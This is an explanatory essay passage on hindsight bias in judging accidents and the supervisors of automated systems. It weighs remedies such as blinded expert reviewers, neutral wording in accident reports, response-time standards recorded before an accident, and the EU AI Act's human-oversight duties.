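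*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) cites mock trials by Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens in which plaintiffs won less often when the trial was split, but received higher damages when they won.

### Reviewers who do not know the outcome

Jurors can rarely avoid learning that someone was hurt, but expert reviewers sometimes can, and there is good evidence that this would affect their judgments. Peters describes a study in which anaesthesiologists judged the care in 21 cases where a patient had been harmed. Some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. Judgments that the care had been appropriate fell by 31 percent when the injury was described as permanent. In another study he describes, 30 percent of doctors and medical students who did not know a patient's diagnosis ranked the correct one as most likely, compared with 50 percent of those who knew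 it and tried to set it aside.

Most of the research on "blinded" experts concerns experts who do not know which side is paying them, rather than experts who do not know the outcome. An intermediary chooses the expert and passes on the case. For *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a staged malpractice trial, and the jurors found blinded experts more credible, according to MPL Association's *Bias in Radiology Litigation*. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* reports that blinding also made experts more credible when mock juries deliberated. These studies measured how persuasive the experts were, not how accurate. An expert who doesn't know who is paying can still have hindsight bias after reading that the patient died.

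Radiology is well suited to blinding reviewers to the outcome, because another radiologist can look at the same image. A reviewer sent only the disputed scan would suspect that somebody had missed something, so the organiser could instead mix it into a batch of ordinary scans and count how many reviewers flag it. If most competent reviewers miss the abnormality, it was hard to see, even if it seems obvious to a witness who knows where to look.

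Investigators could do something similar for Joel by showing reviewers recordings of drivers looking away from the road, including his and Mara's, and stopping each one as the car begins to drift. The reviewers would rate the glances without knowing which one led to a man's death, so the death could not make them harsher on Joel. Companies would have to keep recordings of uneventful trips, and nobody has yet shown that this method would lead to better findings.

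### Rewording accident reports

An investigator who already knows the outcome can still control how a report describes it. Dekker objects to statements about what an operator "should have" or "could have" done, which suggests that the part of a report explaining events should leave them out. An investigator would write that the bend hid the shoulder until after Joel looked down and that his eyes were off the road for three seconds, rather than that he should have seen the man. Statements about what could have happened would still belong in the recommendations.

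Official guidance can make the distortion worse. According to slides published by NASA, English tends to name a doer even for accidental events, and people presume that whoever was closest to an event caused it. The slides quote an accident investigation guide that tells authors to write causal factors in the active voice. This makes sentences clearer, but it also pushes investigators to find a person to use as the subject of each one.

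In *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018), Heraghty, Dekker and Rae tested how a report's style affects its readers. They gave 93 construction staff one of three reports on the same real accident. A fitter working on a scaffold had knocked loose a 3.8-kilogram tool, which fell 16 metres and landed about three metres from another crew, hurting nobody. The company's own report was a single narrative that concentrated on the workers' mistakes. The second report analysed strengths and weaknesses in how the work was organised, and the third gave each person's account in their own words. Readers proposed about three corrective actions each.

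| Report | Actions aimed at the people involved | Actions calling for punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Single narrative | 27 (27.55%) | 4 |
| Organisation of the work | 8 (8%) | 0 |
| Several accounts | 5 (5.15%) | 0 |

The reports led to different recommendations, but wording may not be the reason. The second and third reports contained background facts that the company's report left out, and Heraghty and colleagues acknowledge that these could explain the result. The company's report, as they reprint it, doesn't use "should have" or "could have", so banning those phrases would not have changed it. It conveys criticism in other ways, for example by noting that the tool had no lanyard "despite" the workers' own risk assessment.

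The experiment also did not measure whether the recommendations were any better. Retraining counted as an action aimed at people, but it might have been useful here, since the fitters had left their lanyards in a bag. Researchers would have to follow sites that adopted the recommendations to find out which were best. The tool fell in every version, so the experiment did not measure hindsight bias either. It is good evidence that an investigator's choice of facts and style affects who gets the blame, but only indirect evidence about hindsight.

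### Standards recorded before an accident

Hindsight has less influence on a judgment if the standard of adequate care is already written down. Peters reports that Rachlinski has proposed judging defendants by standards set in advance, such as reliable industry customs, instead of letting juries decide what counts as adequate care. Rachlinski later found that hindsight did not sway judges' rulings on police searches, which follow detailed case law, and this gives the idea some indirect support. But nobody has tested whether written standards make judgments of automation supervisors fairer.

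The most useful record for judging a supervisor would be how long an attentive person takes to respond. Suppose the manufacturer of Joel's car had found, in tests before the accident, that attentive drivers usually take 2.5 seconds to correct a sudden drift. If the car's log showed that it hit the man 1.5 seconds after leaving its lane, a driver watching the road would probably have hit him too. If it took six seconds, Joel's glance would matter a great deal. Knowledge of the death could not have influenced the 2.5-second benchmark. The tests would have to surprise the drivers, because people who expect a failure respond faster.

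A company could also record how often its system fails, which would supply the trustworthy probability that Kneer and Skoczeń's remedy needs. Telling jurors an AI's error rate has helped some radiologists, though not always for sound reasons. The record also has to specify the conditions, because the software might lose the lane once in a million kilometres overall but once in a thousand bends with worn markings. If an expert can choose between those figures after the crash, hindsight can influence the choice.

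The supervisor's duties belong in the record too, including what to watch, when to take over and how long one person may keep watch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act divides some of the responsibility for supervision between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Neither article sets a response time or a failure rate. The developer must make supervisors aware that they may rely too much on the machine, although the supervisors work for the organisation using it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and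 August 2028.

Written duties can also be unfair. A manufacturer could require drivers to watch the road for hours without a break, knowing that people cannot do it, and then blame any driver who failed. A written duty protects supervisors only if somebody has checked that ordinary people can meet it. Peters expects manufacturers and insurers to welcome rules that defer to industry custom, which is a reason not to let industry alone set that custom.

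Making the law more lenient is a cruder alternative. In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou (2025) mathematically model auditors who expect biased judges and therefore take more care than is worthwhile. In their model, capping what auditors must pay, or holding them liable only for gross negligence, generally does not correct this excess care.

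### Whether the remedies discard evidence

*Hindsight Evidence* raises the objection that a bad outcome can be a sign of a bad decision, so hiding the outcome can remove relevant evidence. This applies less to an expert's figure, a warning or a recorded response time, which leave the outcome in view and give people something to weigh against it. Split trials and blinded reviews withhold information, so they need a better answer to the objection.

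An outcome consists of several facts, some more informative than others. The damage to Joel's car may show how fast he was going, so the jury should hear about it. Whether the man died or broke a leg may depend on where he was standing. Once the jury knows the speed, the severity of the injury reveals almost nothing about how carefully Joel drove. Yet in Groebe's experiment, merely imagining worse damage raised findings of liability by 24 percentage points. Withholding the severity of an injury can therefore remove a good deal of distortion while losing little useful evidence. More would be lost where severity is itself a clue, as when an adviser loses 99 percent of a client's money.

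Investigators could also withhold the outcome from reviewers only at first. Reviewers would write down their judgment of the operator from the record alone, then learn how the case ended and explain any change they made. Hedden's argument allows a change only if the reviewer can name something the outcome revealed about what the operator knew or what the evidence supported. Investigators could adopt this procedure without changing any law, but it too is untested.

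Peters objects more broadly that correcting one bias may make verdicts less accurate overall. Jurors often distrust plaintiffs' motives, and many injured people never manage to bring a claim. If these disadvantages already offset hindsight bias, removing that bias alone would favour defendants. He therefore wants lawmakers to first test relatively even-handed changes, such as split trials, unanimous verdicts, letting jurors take notes and ask questions, and explaining hindsight bias to them.
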